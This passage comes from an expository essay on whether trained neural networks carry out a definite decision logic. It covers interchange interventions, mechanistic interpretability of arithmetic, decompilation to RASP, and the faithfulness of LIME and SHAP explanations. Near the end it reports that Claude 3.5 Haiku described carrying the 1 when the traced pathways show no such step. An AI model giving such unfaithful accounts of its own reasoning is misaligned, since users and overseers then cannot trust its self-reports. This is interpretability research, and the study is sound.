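The mapping may translate different values the same way. Suppose the lending classifier adds up income and clean record first, getting 0, 1 or 2, then adds twice the guarantor and subtracts 1.5. If 2 translates as "yes" and both 0 and 1 as "no", copying this partial sum between applicants has the same effect as copying A in the stepwise program, so the classifier carries out the lender's rule. If it instead adds income and guarantor first and the clean record afterwards, no partial sum corresponds to "income and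 clean record". Whether the classifier has the lender's logic therefore depends on the order of calculation as well as the four weights.

A swap of this kind, which gives a variable the value it would have had for another input, is called an interchange intervention. Success is usually measured by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. Eight applicants give 64 ordered pairs, including each applicant paired with itself. The stepwise program scores 100 per cent. Copying whole row numbers in the lookup program scores 62.5 per cent, since 40 of the 64 results match. Copying a state that has no effect on the decision would score 81 per cent, because under the lender's rule many swaps should leave the decision unchanged. We therefore need to know what a useless mapping would score before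 we can interpret a high score.

Geiger and colleagues give a small hand-built network as an example. Its task is to determine whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. For each pair, one neuron subtracts the second item's number from the first's, another does the reverse, and both turn negative results into 0. If the items match, both neurons are at 0. The mapping translates these two neurons into one variable, "same", which is "yes" when their activations are equal.

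Training seldom produces anything this tidy, because it tends to spread several pieces of information over the same neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is A + G and another's is A − G, where A and G are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Neither neuron stands for A, but half their sum is A and half their difference is G. For an applicant with only a guarantor, the activations are 1 and −1. To set A to 1, the engineer converts the activations into A and G, changes A, and converts back, which gives 2 and 0.

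Researchers call the conversion an alignment map. It must be reversible, and here it rotates and rescales the axes. In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so researchers learn it with a method called distributed alignment search. The method runs many swaps and adjusts the map until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's. The researchers then measure the accuracy on held-out swaps. Learning the map helps with the difficulty that Davies's criterion faced, because the method can find a common cause that is spread over many neurons. But part of what the researchers test is then a map they trained themselves.

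### Rocks, walls and untrained networks

Philosophers had already worried that, under some mapping, any physical system can count as performing a computation. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. For example, a rock passes through one physical state after another. If we label the first state "A", the second "B" and the third "A" again, the rock has gone through the steps of a machine that alternates between A and B. Searle (2002) similarly argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the moving molecules in a wall must somewhere contain a pattern with the same form as the word-processing program WordStar.

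Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers that implementing a computation takes much more. The system must also make the right transitions in circumstances that did not arise, and the parts of its state must affect one another as the parts of the computation do. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that, over any finite period, an open system still matches one run of the automaton. Whatever this debate implies about minds, its original subject, a decision logic has to cover runs that did not happen. For example, a refused applicant may ask whether a guarantor would have helped, and the answer depends on such a run.

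Interchange interventions test exactly such runs, so causal abstraction seemed safe from Putnam's argument. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it is not, if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
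- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps between states that the inputs can produce, including states that result from earlier swaps. This is the kind of test researchers run.

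The lookup program shows on a small scale how a mapping can succeed like this. Each applicant's row number is 1, plus 4 for an income, 2 for a clean record and 1 for a guarantor. An engineer can decode this number into two parts, one for income and record and one for the guarantor. To copy "income and clean record" from row 7 into row 5, the engineer combines the first part of row 7 with the second part of row 5 and encodes the result as a row number. This gives row 7, "approve". All 64 swaps now come out as the lender's rule predicts. The program hasn't changed and never separates these facts, so the separation comes from the engineer's decoding.

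Sutter and colleagues' proof goes further. Because no two inputs share activations, the map can give each state that occurs a code that identifies the whole input, and hence the value of every variable in the algorithm. A swap then creates combinations of codes that may never occur in normal running. The map can send each new combination to activations that no input produces but that lead to the output the algorithm requires. There are always enough such activations, because activations are real numbers and far outnumber the inputs. But to build such a map, one must already know the algorithm's output after every swap. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning a fit to particular cases that need not carry over to others.

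Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They trained small networks to compare two pairs of items, as in Geiger and colleagues' example, and tried to match the networks to three algorithms. With maps limited to rotations and reflections, the two algorithms that check whether items are the same matched the early layers well and the third layer much worse. With flexible non-linear maps, these two algorithms matched every layer almost perfectly, and even untrained networks with random weights scored over 80 per cent. The third algorithm, which copies the first item and then calculates the answer in one step, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible maps were too small.

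They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In one input, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the text breaks off just before naming the person Kristi gives it to. The right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear, and uses it to choose the name. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with flexible maps the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. An untrained model cannot complete the sentence, so its own outputs do not even match the algorithm's. The ability to choose the right name after a swap must have come largely from the map.

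### Limits on the mapping

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. The online essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* defends this remedy on grounds of computational complexity. A map that makes a rock run a program has to list the program's steps, so the map does the computing and the rock contributes nothing. The same argument applies to the map for an untrained language model.

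It is hard to decide how simple is simple enough. Decoding a row number takes only a little arithmetic, so a generous limit would allow it. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same problem with probes, small models that learn to read a property from a network's activations. A complex probe may memorise the answers instead of finding what the network uses. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise complexity but never agreed on one. Without an agreed limit, two researchers can run the same swaps on the same network and disagree about whether it carries out a rule.

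Most studies choose linear maps, in particular rotations. One reason is that each layer of a network begins by calculating weighted sums, so later layers can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Allowing only linear maps also rules out the trick with the row number, because rescaling a single number cannot split it into separate facts. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more successful during training, roughly in step with the model's own ability, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

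Searching only with linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which is disputed. If a network carries out a rule using states that no linear map can isolate, the search will miss it. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store information nonlinearly. These networks store a symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction. The researchers know of no such case in a large pretrained language model. A failed linear search is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that a language model lacks a particular logic.

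Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The map had evidently learned about particular names and not about a general variable for their order. Geiger and colleagues see this kind of test as important because the reason to attribute an algorithm to a system is to predict what it will do in cases nobody has tried. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches should also manage pairs of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. Similarly, the lookup program has no answer for an applicant whose row is missing, but the stepwise program does, because it needs no examples.

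Testing on new inputs still requires judgement about which inputs are new in the relevant way. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps did well on held-back examples that resembled the training data, and failed only when the names changed. A network may also fail because it carries out a rule for dollars but does not recognise lira. In that case its logic is real but narrow, and we must specify the inputs for which it carries out the rule.

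Geiger and colleagues accept an even less welcome consequence, that a network implements every algorithm that can be found in it using some map, because an engineer can use each map to control the network. They add that most such claims explain little. They also describe the maps as strikingly hard to find and say that flexible networks could not learn them, but in the main experiments that was true only of the maps for the algorithm that copies the first item. Flexible networks easily learned the maps for the other algorithms, so the difficulty of learning maps does little to limit which algorithms a network counts as implementing.

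The permissive sense of "implements" is useless for judging the charge against trained models, because by that standard even an untrained network would have every decision logic at once. Researchers who claim that a network carries out a rule should state what kind of map they allowed and show that the same kind of map fails on an untrained copy of the network. They should also show that the rule predicts the network's decisions after swaps between inputs unlike those used to find the map.

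## What has been found inside trained networks

The fifth step of the charge is that a model's decisions have no logic for an explanation to describe. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability test this by changing the activations inside trained networks. They have had the most success with small networks trained on a single task.

### A network that adds by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 50 is 37. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, which processes its input as a row of tokens, here the two numbers and an equals sign. A transformer's attention heads copy information from one position to another, and its MLP layers, made of ordinary neurons, process each position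 separately. This one had four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest, where it eventually got almost every answer right.

The network adds much as one would on a clock face, by turning a hand, except that it uses five hands that turn at different speeds. The speeds k are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and at speed k the number a corresponds to ka/113 turns. With w = 2πk/113, the steps are:

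1. The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points into the point for the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
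4. The network adds these values over the five speeds and outputs the c with the highest total.

A single speed would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At speed 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At speed 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five speeds count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

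The researchers first noticed regular waves in the weights and activations. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variation. Such patterns show that the network contains the information, but it might not use it. To test this, the researchers altered the network and measured its loss (the value of the cost function), which was 0.00000024 before any change.

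| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 3% higher |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that stand for a + b | 77% lower |
| Keep only the five speeds in the output | 70% lower |
| Keep only ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each speed | 50% lower |
| Remove those ten directions | rises to 5.27, worse than guessing (4.73) |

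This is good evidence that the network carries out the rotation rule. The formulas leave unexplained a few per cent of the variation in the ten directions and much of the activity of the other 79 neurons. The network did better without most of this remainder, so the remainder is probably noise.

The training history provides a control, because the network's logic changed completely while its answers to the training examples stayed correct. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised these examples without using the five speeds. Over the next 8,000 passes, it still answered them correctly, but removing the five speeds did more and more damage. It succeeded on new pairs only after that, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

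*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, so knowing the task is not enough to know what logic a network uses.

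A network that looks messy inside may still have a logic. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, and earlier studies found so many frequencies in them that the method seemed much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents.

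### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods look less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models, the largest with 70 billion weights. One of their prompts was "226 − 68 =". To find the parts of the model that mattered, they replaced activations with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed.

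In Llama3-8B, the model the researchers describe most fully, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. When they held everything outside this circuit at its average value, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance. About 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each of the later layers were enough for correct answers.

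Most of these neurons respond to a narrow pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when the two operands are equal, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. The researchers could assign 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to types like these. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

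A simplified example with three neurons shows how such a bag can find an exact answer. Suppose one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another results from 130 to 160, and a third results ending in 8. All three are active for 226 − 68. Many numbers get support from one or two of them, but only 158 gets it from all three.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems to which that type applied, and by less on other problems. The drop was limited partly because several types contribute to every answer. When the researchers selected neurons to suit each problem, switching off 25 per layer brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero. These results support the claim that the models carry out a rule of this general form, in which many conditions each add some support to an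 answer and the model gives the answer with the most support. They do not establish the whole rule, because 9 per cent of the important neurons fit no type and the researchers chose the types by looking for patterns that people would recognise.

A bag of heuristics has both steps and conditions, so it is a decision logic, although the paper's title suggests that the critics were right. MYCIN also combined many narrow rules, each with its own strength, but its programmers had written the rules down. A full statement of how Llama3-8B subtracts would list thousands of conditions, each with its strength and the cases in which it fails to respond. "The model subtracts" is much shorter, but it describes the usual results and not the steps.

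The longer account, in terms of heuristics, also helps explain the model's mistakes. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems that the model got wrong than to those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Someone who thought the model carried out ordinary subtraction would have no reason to look for either pattern.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, including two of the same ones, and concluded that they add by a neater method, rotation. The activations for a number lie roughly on a helix, which combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers with a straight line for size. The position on the circle of period 10, for example, gives the last digit.

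To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one addition problem and inserted activations for a number from another problem. The real activations raised the score of the other problem's answer by 8.3. Values calculated from the fitted helix raised it by 7.2, compared with 6.1 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models must also use something else for those tasks.

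The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers could get its information from the circle of period 2. A model may also use both methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges that heuristics and exact computation may coexist, and that its tests cannot single out one algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

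Whatever method the models use for arithmetic, it does not seem to depend on how the problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found a compact set of neurons that was important in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. It is less clear that the formats share a method, because the researchers copied activations from the later layers, where the answer is already readable, and so may have copied a finished answer.

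### Turning networks into programs

If a network carries out an algorithm, we might hope to write it as a program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated this for small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations match a transformer's. Some operations gather information from other positions, as attention heads do, and others transform each position separately, as MLP layers do.

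The method first translates the network into a program that reproduces it exactly, provided that a simpler operation can replace one scaling step in the network. This program is usually far too long to read, so the researchers remove every part that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replace learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "find the same token". They count the result as a success if it agrees with the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

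One four-layer network finds the most frequent character in a string. Its first translation into a program has 16,201,616 lines, which the method cuts to three. The short program counts how often each character occurs and outputs the one with the highest count. For a one-layer network trained on the same task, the method cuts 56 lines to an equivalent three.

Another program copies strings in which no symbol repeats. Suppose the string is D, A, C. The program labels each position with the symbol before it, so the position of C is labelled A. After writing A, the program finds the position labelled A and writes C, the symbol at that position.

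Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Their method worked only on networks that coped with the longer inputs:

| Tasks | Decompiled, if the network coped with longer inputs | Decompiled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

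Agreement on 90 per cent of inputs would by itself show only that the network's behaviour fits the program. There is evidence that the network carries out the program, because the program's remaining lines come from the network's own calculation and still produce its output after the researchers have removed the rest. This evidence is weaker where the researchers refitted a component to make it simpler. The program may also leave up to a tenth of the network's answers unexplained. The program exists only outside the network, which does not use it to compute answers.

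Huang and colleagues think the networks they could not decompile probably rely on heuristics that do not extend to longer inputs. From some of these networks, they could extract a program that was accurate only for short inputs, but from others they could not extract even that. The method also failed on five networks that handled longer inputs. For brackets, it succeeded at nesting depths of two, four and twelve but failed at three, where the simpler scaling step did not work. As with multiplication modulo a prime, failure to find a short program is weak evidence that a network has no definite steps.

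### What separately trained networks share

An algorithm found in one network might be an accident of one training run. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for what separately trained networks have in common. The simplest test trained three small transformers, from different random starting points, on sequences of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before, with fixed probabilities. The trained networks predicted the next symbol about equally well, but their weights had almost nothing in common.

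In each network, Schiffman looked for directions in the activations that were both highly active and influential on the output. Three of the 64 directions formed an "algorithmic core". Keeping only this core preserved the network's accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The cores pointed in different directions in the three networks but held almost identical information, with correlations near 0.99. The pattern of change from one symbol to the next also matched the probabilities that had generated the sequences. Schiffman then applied the method to modular addition and found rotations without having specified them in advance.

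Schiffman then examined six language models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights. In all six, a single direction in a late layer largely controlled whether the model used a singular or a plural verb. On a scale where 1 is a perfect preference, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal, keeping only this direction gave scores of at least 0.91, removing it gave at most 0.25, and flipping it gave at most 0.10. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping it cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. With similar interventions during longer passages, GPT-2 Medium wrote that "all men is created equal".

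The models therefore carry out one step of the grammatical rule, using the subject's number to choose the form of the verb. The direction can also misrepresent the number, as a genuine representation must be able to do, and the verb then agrees with the wrong number. These tests do not show how the models identify "key" rather than "cabinets" as the subject.

In a second task, which involved two linked steps, the models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". On such sentences, flexible maps had matched an algorithm even to untrained networks. Schiffman used only linear directions, at the repeated name and at the end of the sentence, and tested them on new names and new sentence patterns. Keeping only these directions gave scores above 0.99, and removing them gave scores between 0.53 and 0.69. Flipping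 them at either place alone gave scores below 0.07, which means the models usually chose the wrong name.

Schiffman also fitted a linear formula that maps the first set of directions to the second, using only undisturbed runs. When activations at the repeated name were swapped, the formula predicted 61 to 87 per cent of the resulting change at the end of the sentence. This is good evidence that the models carry out the two steps in sequence. The rest of the change remains unexplained, as does how the models first detect a repeated name.

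### A formula from number theory

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) reports a network that appears to have rediscovered a formula it was not given. The task concerns elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve has finitely many solutions in fractions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1. For most primes p, the curve's trace aₚ is p + 1 minus the number of solutions in arithmetic modulo p, where the count includes one point "at infinity".

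Konda trained 50 two-layer transformers on a set of 62,298 curves, holding back a fifth for testing. Each network received a curve's first 128 traces, rescaled, and predicted whether the curve's rank was 0 or 1. On average, the networks classified 98.7 per cent of rank-0 curves and 99.5 per cent of rank-1 curves correctly.

Number theorists already had a rough method for this, the Mestre-Nagao sum. It multiplies each trace aₚ by log p / p, adds the results for all suitable primes below a limit B, and divides by log B. For a large B, the sum should be near ½ for rank 0 and near −½ for rank 1. Like the lending classifier, it is a weighted sum with a threshold.

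In the network that Konda studied most closely, the neuron that best separated the two ranks used almost the same weights as the formula. The correlation was 0.952 between the two sets of weights and 0.997 between their rank orders. Of the five most discriminating neurons that respond to rank-0 curves, three matched the formula closely and two only loosely.

The network clearly fits the classification, but the evidence that it carries out the Mestre-Nagao rule is mostly correlational. Konda estimated the neurons' weights by regression, which explained 81 to 89 per cent of the variation in their inputs. A separate classifier that read 20 neurons scored 0.992, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's own output weights scored 0.956 on the same neurons, so the network evidently uses them differently from that classifier.

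Konda swapped activations between curves, showing which input positions mattered. The trace for 31 had the largest effect, although the attention head examined gave it almost no attention. The trace for 11 received much more attention but had little effect. Konda also switched off one neuron, which changed the output slightly. Unlike Nanda and colleagues' work on addition, none of these experiments replaced the neurons with the formula. The Mestre-Nagao sum alone scores about 0.95 and the whole network at least 0.999, so even if the network calculates the sum, it must do something more.

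### Larger models and less orderly tasks

The fifth step is therefore false as a general claim about trained networks, since some of them carry out definite steps without consulting a written rule. But nobody can yet state the steps behind most decisions by a large language model. The largest model in these studies has 70 billion weights and dates from 2024, and the researchers did not look inside the strongest current models. They also chose tasks with clear right answers. Schiffman's method needs a precise question about each task before it can find a core, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse a single-layer network.

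Huang and colleagues have not applied their method to language models. They doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, because its training text is so varied, but they think the model may contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have already found attention heads in language models that copy text the same way the extracted copying program does.

Another obstacle is superposition, in which a network spreads several features over the same neurons. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by changing the architecture. The modified transformer keeps each intermediate value in its own slot, which lets the researchers convert the trained network into Python code. This does not reveal the logic of an ordinary transformer, whose values have no such slots.

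Part of the difficulty may come from the tasks. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a transformer's weights directly, without training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting, the best agent's networks got every test question right. The smallest networks that were fully accurate on the development examples typically had fewer than 200 weights. Another session of the agent could use a description of at most 200 words to rebuild a network that also got everything right.

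The agents' networks did less well on language tasks. The best network for judging whether a text was positive or negative used 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule that reversed positive words after a negation. When deciding whether two sentences meant the same thing, the agents' networks did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Nobody knows a short, exact rule for such judgements. A trained network that makes them well may have a long logic because the task requires one.

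## When an explanation describes the decision and when it only agrees with it

People who use large models receive explanations of decisions even when nobody knows the steps behind them. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision. It is plausible if people find it convincing. It agrees with the model if people can use it to predict the model's outputs correctly. A model's accuracy is how often its decisions are correct. An explanation of an accurate model can be plausible and agree with every output but still be unfaithful.

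People are poor at telling plausible explanations from faithful ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which users trusted placebo explanations, which had no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. In another study, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

### How LIME and SHAP work

A surrogate is a simple model built to imitate a complicated one. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, writes the requirement as M(x) ≈ f(x): for an input x, the surrogate M should give roughly the same output as the original model f. LIME builds a surrogate for the neighbourhood of a single case:

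1. It makes altered copies of the input.
2. It runs the original model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs and presents the weights as the explanation.

Suppose we apply this to the lender's stepwise program, which first checks for both an income (I) and a clean record (R), then for a guarantor (G). The applicant has only an income, and the program has refused the loan. There are eight possible versions of the applicant, counting the original. If each changed fact halves a version's weight, the best-fitting sum is

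score = −0.07 + 0.22·I + 0.44·R + 0.78·G

If a score of 0.5 or more means approval, this sum agrees with the program on all eight versions. The applicant scores 0.15 and is refused. But in the sum, the income brings this applicant 0.22 closer to a loan, while the program gives no partial credit. Without a clean record, the program stores "no" for its first check whether or not there is an income. LIME would give the same explanation for the lookup program, which has no first check, because LIME uses only the outputs.

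SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected output. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order of revealing them. The results always add up to the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output.

SHAP values can add up correctly and still credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose another lender's model reads only the repayment record, giving 1 for a clean record and 0 otherwise. Half the applicants have both an income and a clean record, and the other half have neither, so the average output is 0.5. An applicant with both gets 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and SHAP divides that 0.5 between the two features. If it reveals the income first, the expected output rises to 1, because everybody with an income has a clean record, and the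 record then adds nothing. If it reveals the record first, the record gets the whole 0.5. SHAP averages the two orders, so income and record get 0.25 each, even though the model doesn't use income.

This happens when SHAP estimates the missing features from applicants who share the known ones. Another version fills them in at random, regardless of the known ones. Revealing the income then changes nothing, and the record correctly gets all the credit. In Pearl's hierarchy, the first version corresponds to seeing and the second to doing. The second version's drawback is that it runs the model on applicants with an income but no clean record. The lender has never had such applicants, and a complicated model may behave oddly on them.

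Such errors matter most when the feature is sensitive. Afroogh and colleagues cite work in which explanations made models seem to depend on race when they depended on a correlated feature, such as age. Páez adds that explanations of single decisions are often unstable. Repeating the sampling can change them, and researchers have shown that both LIME and SHAP can be deliberately manipulated. If two runs give conflicting explanations of the same decision by an unchanged model, at least one of them is unfaithful.

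Páez prefers a surrogate for the whole model, such as a short decision tree, which gives lay users a rough idea of what the model does. But Páez says such surrogates give no information about the model's algorithm. They are meant to agree with the model's decisions, and a user who wants to know the steps behind those decisions needs a different kind of explanation.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation of a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, must be wrong somewhere. As quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), she reasoned that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original. If people still need the original, the explanation must differ from it in some cases, and users don't know which. Afroogh and colleagues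 add that explanations tend to be less accurate near the boundary between two decisions, which is where people most want them.

This is a good argument against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but a weaker one against an explanation that describes only part of what happened. "The program refused you because you had neither a clean record nor a guarantor" is true of the stepwise program, though it leaves most of the program out. MYCIN's printout of a single rule was incomplete in the same way.

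The argument also makes faithfulness look easier than it is. The LIME sum above could replace the lender's program without changing any decision and still misdescribe how the program decides. An explanation is faithful only if its outputs match the program's and the steps it mentions are steps the program takes. This applies to weighted sums, sets of similar past cases and logical proofs that certain facts fix the result.

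Afroogh and colleagues hold that a post-hoc surrogate is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown". The second possibility leaves more room for faithful surrogates than Rudin's argument does, because researchers who can intervene on a model can sometimes find out whether a surrogate is faithful.

### Do people give faithful reasons?

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli replies to Rudin that we do not hold people to this standard. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know which considerations persuaded the majority, not see scans of the members' brains. Zerilli argues that an explanation of an automated decision is often good enough if it is brief, resembles the way people explain their own actions by citing beliefs and goals, and lets others predict what the system will do.

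In one of Zerilli's examples, LIME showed that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns this can dismiss snow as a reason without knowing any of the classifier's weights. Likewise, a prisoner who learns that Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing raised a risk score has grounds for a legal challenge.

Both examples depend on the explanation being right about what the system used. Zerilli agrees that the cited factors must have been "in fact operative", and treats successful prediction as the check. But prediction is not always enough. Zerilli considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, and an explanation that cites race, which is correlated with both. The explanation may predict most scores, and Zerilli calls it valuable though somewhat misleading. But it would fail for a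 prisoner whose history is unusual for their race, and a prisoner who relied on it would challenge the wrong part of the model. Prediction is a better check if it covers cases that don't fit these correlations.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on different grounds, arguing that they can help clinicians even when they are not faithful. In one study they cite, radiologists working with a model were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when it also highlighted the parts of the x-ray that had influenced it most. They became more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

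In a study of 457 clinicians that Afroogh and colleagues cite, however, a biased model shown with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. Whether an explanation helps therefore seems to depend on the task and the model.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, depending on what people want from it. A highlighted patch can draw a radiologist's eye to a lesion even if it doesn't show how the network used the patch. A refused applicant, however, usually wants to know what to change. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal, when the real reason is that it would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but staff who then find the money will be refused again, because the decision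 didn't depend on money.

### The model that said it carried the one

Language models' verbal explanations of themselves may also be unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The technical account, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, traces which learned features influenced which others as the model computed the answer. The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what each addition feature responded to.

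The model used two pathways at once. In the first, features for rough sizes, such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". The model's answer was 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it gives the right result for every sum, so the reply is plausible and agrees with the answer. The reply is also partly right, since one pathway did combine the 6 and the 9. But the traced pathways contain no carried 1, and the reply omits the rough estimate. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found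 the same features active.

The researchers have good evidence that the last-digit feature does what its label suggests, because it also appeared in text unrelated to sums. When the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to add 36 to 1959 to get the year. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

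Anthropic attributes the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and to add by whatever means reduced its errors. If so, asking a model how it reached a decision is weak evidence of how it did. Anthropic also says that its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it shows may be artefacts of the tools. The untraced part could include a carried 1, though the two pathways are enough to produce the answer without one.

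A model's explanation of its answer can also be accurate. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before it answered, though the question did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The explanation named something that had produced the answer, though it left out much else that was active.

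### Reasoning written before the answer

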